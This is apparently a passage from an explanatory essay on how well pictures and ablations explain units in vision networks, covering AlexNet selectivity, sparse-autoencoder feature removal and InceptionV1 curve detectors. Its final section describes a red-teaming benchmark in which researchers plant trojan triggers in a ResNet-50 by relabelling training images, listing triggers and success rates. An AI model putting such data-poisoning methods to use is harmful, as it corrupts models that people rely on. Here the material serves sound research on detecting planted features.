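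A small loss is also hard to interpret because other units may compensate. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with half the channels in one layer randomly switched off, later removing any single unit from that layer did much less damage to the worst-hit class. The network had still learned to recognise bedrooms, but without depending heavily on one unit.

### Does a butterfly detector detect butterflies?

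A unit can matter to a class without detecting it reliably. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined thousands of units in AlexNet using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit looked like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed one. Its class selectivity was 0.92 on the measure that Morcos and colleagues used.

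But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs, and 72 of the others did not activate the unit at all. A lower threshold catches more butterflies but also many other things. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold that best separated butterflies from the rest, over 99% of the photographs above it showed something else. They conclude that the unit responds to some unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes, which the top 60 photographs alone would not reveal.

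The figure of 99% sounds worse than it is, because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. If a unit exceeded its threshold for 95% of monarchs and only 10% of other photographs, the photographs above the threshold would still include about 72,000 without monarchs and only 1,179 with them, so 98% would be wrong. The same applies to one of the best examples in the study of scenes by Bau and colleagues, a unit that responds to aeroplanes although no training label named them. It separated two ImageNet classes of aeroplane from the other 998 classes with 85.6% accuracy, giving the two groups equal weight. If it was equally accurate on both groups, only about 1% of the ImageNet photographs above its threshold would show aeroplanes.

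Some apparent errors may also not be errors. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so if a bus detector responds to a bus in a photograph labelled "traffic light", the response counts as a false alarm. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to deserve the name "object detector" is partly a question of terminology. The more modest claim that a unit helps the network recognise monarchs is the one that matters for a picture, and it can be true even if the unit is also active for other things.

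They also showed people 100 images made with an image generator for each unit, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59.3% of the output units, but for only 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the layer after it. They told viewers to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect detector of stripes would have counted as uninterpretable. The low percentages therefore don't mean that the other units' pictures were noise.

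### Removing features from newer encoders

Recent studies remove features of sparse autoencoders or similar networks instead of single units. *SALVE* did this in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on ten classes. For each class, it found the autoencoder feature with the largest average value. It then weakened the classifier's final weights in proportion to how much they depended on that feature. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on other classes.

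The autoencoder worked on the last activations before the output, and the method chose the feature because it was strong for churches, so this result is less surprising than it seems. It also does not show that the feature is the only correct description of what the network uses, because two other editing methods reduced accuracy on a class to nearly zero as well.

A feature shared by two classes was more informative. Its top images showed tower-like structures on both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which *SALVE* attributes to churches having other features to rely on, such as stained glass. The top images alone could not have revealed this difference, or that the edit would also make the network slightly better at recognising chainsaws.

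Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, removed features from three vision encoders. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the outputs of a transformer's feed-forward layers from features in the same and earlier layers. They used its weights to estimate how strongly one feature raises another's activation, then multiplied each estimate by how often the two features were active together, so that rare pairings would count for little. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they set the ten features with the strongest links to their average values.

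| Encoder | Accuracy with nothing removed | Ten random features removed | Ten features chosen only for being active together | Ten features with the strongest links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Transformer trained with labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The random removals are a weak control. Only about 35 of a layer's 6,144 features are active at once, so ten drawn at random would rarely be active for a given photograph, and removing them should do little. Removing features that are active together with the class's other features is a closer comparison. CLIP's accuracy is 0.22, compared with 0.50 under that control, which is still a large difference. DINO's is 0.62, compared with 0.72. CLIP's accuracy also rose from 0.60 to 0.66 after random removals, so a change of a few points may not mean anything.

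### Ten curve detectors

Ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1 are probably the most thoroughly studied family of units. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) argues that each one detects curves at a particular angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven arguments for this, which are useful together because each counts against a different alternative explanation.

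The researchers searched for synthetic images that activate each unit, and the search always produced curves, even when it was rewarded for varied images. This is evidence against the units responding about equally to several unrelated things. It is also evidence against them merely responding to something found near curves in photographs, since the search adds only what raises the activation. It doesn't show how the units behave at ordinary activations.

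Many of the photographs that most activated unit 379 showed clocks. To find out what else activated it, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images from across its whole range of activations. He sorted them by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images with no curve. Images that activated the unit strongly almost always contained curves. But the unit is active for 11% of image patches, mostly weakly, and he could see no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly.

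The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size, so that an activation of 500 counted as much as 50 activations of 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activity. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors or noisy images, and pictures of what had activated the unit in those cases often showed faint curves. But those pictures combine features from the previous layer using the unit's weights, so they could make scattered edges look like a curve.

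**Drawn curves.** Drawings can help show whether a unit responds to curves or to objects that contain them, such as clocks. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves with different angles and radii on plain backgrounds, and some raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. When they rotated photographs, one unit's activation fell as the next unit's rose, which suggests that the units detect the same shape at different angles.

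A unit might still respond to any shape containing a suitably angled line. To test this, the researchers drew corners from two straight lines. The unit responded weakly when one line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and more strongly when both did. Its response grew as they rounded the corner into an arc. So the unit responds to lines and corners, but less than to curves. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in angle or radius could move the activation by several standard deviations.

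**Reading the weights.** The unit gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights from detectors at a similar angle lie along the shape of a curve, while detectors at the opposite angle have negative weights there. The arrangement rotates with the preferred angle from one unit to the next. This counts against an accidental match between the unit and the test images, because it shows how the network computes the response. It is also good evidence of learning, because random weights are very unlikely to form the same curve ten times at ten different angles, though the seven arguments include no comparison with an untrained network. Many smaller weights remain unexplained, so the unit could still have a rare second trigger.

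In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors in the expected way, which is evidence that the network uses these detectors. A stronger test would be to predict the effect of editing those connections, then edit them and check. Olah and colleagues suggest such predictions as a way to prove an account of a circuit wrong.

An explanation read from a network's weights could sound right but omit the mechanism that produces the behaviour. To test their explanation of curve units, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand, using only the principles they had identified. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of angles and radii, so the principles are sufficient to produce the main behaviour. The hand-built units performed less well on colours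 and textures, so the principles do not account for everything the originals do.

Even these curve detectors are not fully explained. Their synthetic images contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call combing. Combing might help the units detect wheel spokes or fur, or it might be a side effect of how the network builds them. It also appears in networks trained on scenes, so it is not specific to ImageNet.

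The family also has gaps at certain angles that no single unit covers, though some "double curve" units respond to curves at two quite different angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer and found curve features at several of the missing angles. One double curve unit split mainly into two single-curve features and a weaker double one. As Gorton raised the penalty that keeps features sparse, the double feature shrank and the single ones grew, which suggests that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder. The network had apparently learned curve detectors that we would miss by looking at pictures of its units one at a time.

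### Features planted on purpose

For natural units, there is no known correct answer to check a visualisation against. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created a test with known answers by planting 12 features, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. One makes it answer "cicada" when the image contains a fork. If a method's pictures for the "cicada" output reveal what raises it, people should be able to tell from them that forks do.

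The researchers planted the trojans by altering or relabelling a small share of ImageNet's training images, then training the network for two more passes through the whole set. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Kind of trigger | Triggers and the answers they cause | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji (bullfrog), clownfish (albatross), green star (orangutan), strawberry (goose) | 92–98% |
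| The style of the whole image | Jaguar (vizsla), elephant skin (ice cream), jellybeans (ruler), wood grain (capuchin) | 82–100% |
| An object already in the photograph | Fork (cicada), apple (bucket), sandwich (mobile phone), doughnut (spoonbill) | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers each work on only one class of image. The green star, for instance, makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan but should not affect how it labels a dog. The researchers taught the network this restriction by adding the same star to images of other classes without changing their labels.

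The researchers tested seven existing methods of making pictures and two new ones, and judged each by how much it helped people find the triggers. Four of the methods were versions of activation maximisation, applied either to the output unit for the wrong answer or to the ten units in the previous layer that raised that output most. For each method, they made 100 pictures per trojan and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective, so nobody selected pictures for looking like the trigger.

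On average, the most helpful existing method used an image generator to design a patch, pasted the patch into many photographs, and adjusted it until the network gave the wrong answer. The researchers also used patches to plant four of the trojans, which may have favoured this method. Casper and colleagues conclude that all the methods leave much room for improvement. One of their new methods pastes natural images instead of generated ones, because a generated patch that looks like a fork may fool the network through a hidden pattern unrelated to forks.

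The researchers also tested 16 kinds of saliency map on an easier task. They gave each one an image containing a patch trigger and checked whether it marked the patch. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

Planted features may be easier to find than natural ones. The researchers chose triggers that most people would recognise, and networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly. A patch that works on any image appears in about one training image in 3,000, or roughly 430 of ImageNet's 1.28 million. An average class has about 1,280 images, so with these added, around a quarter of the images labelled "bullfrog" would contain the smiley. Few accidental associations are likely to be this common. The benchmark also doesn't cover learned patterns that people cannot recognise, since every trigger has a name.

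In other ways planted features may be harder to find. "Bullfrog" still has its ordinary features, so a search can raise the output by drawing a frog without ever finding the smiley. A trigger that depends on a wallet requires the right combination of star and background. The object triggers work less than half the time, so they may influence the search only weakly. Failing to find a planted feature shows that a picture can omit something the network responds to, but not how often pictures of natural units do so.
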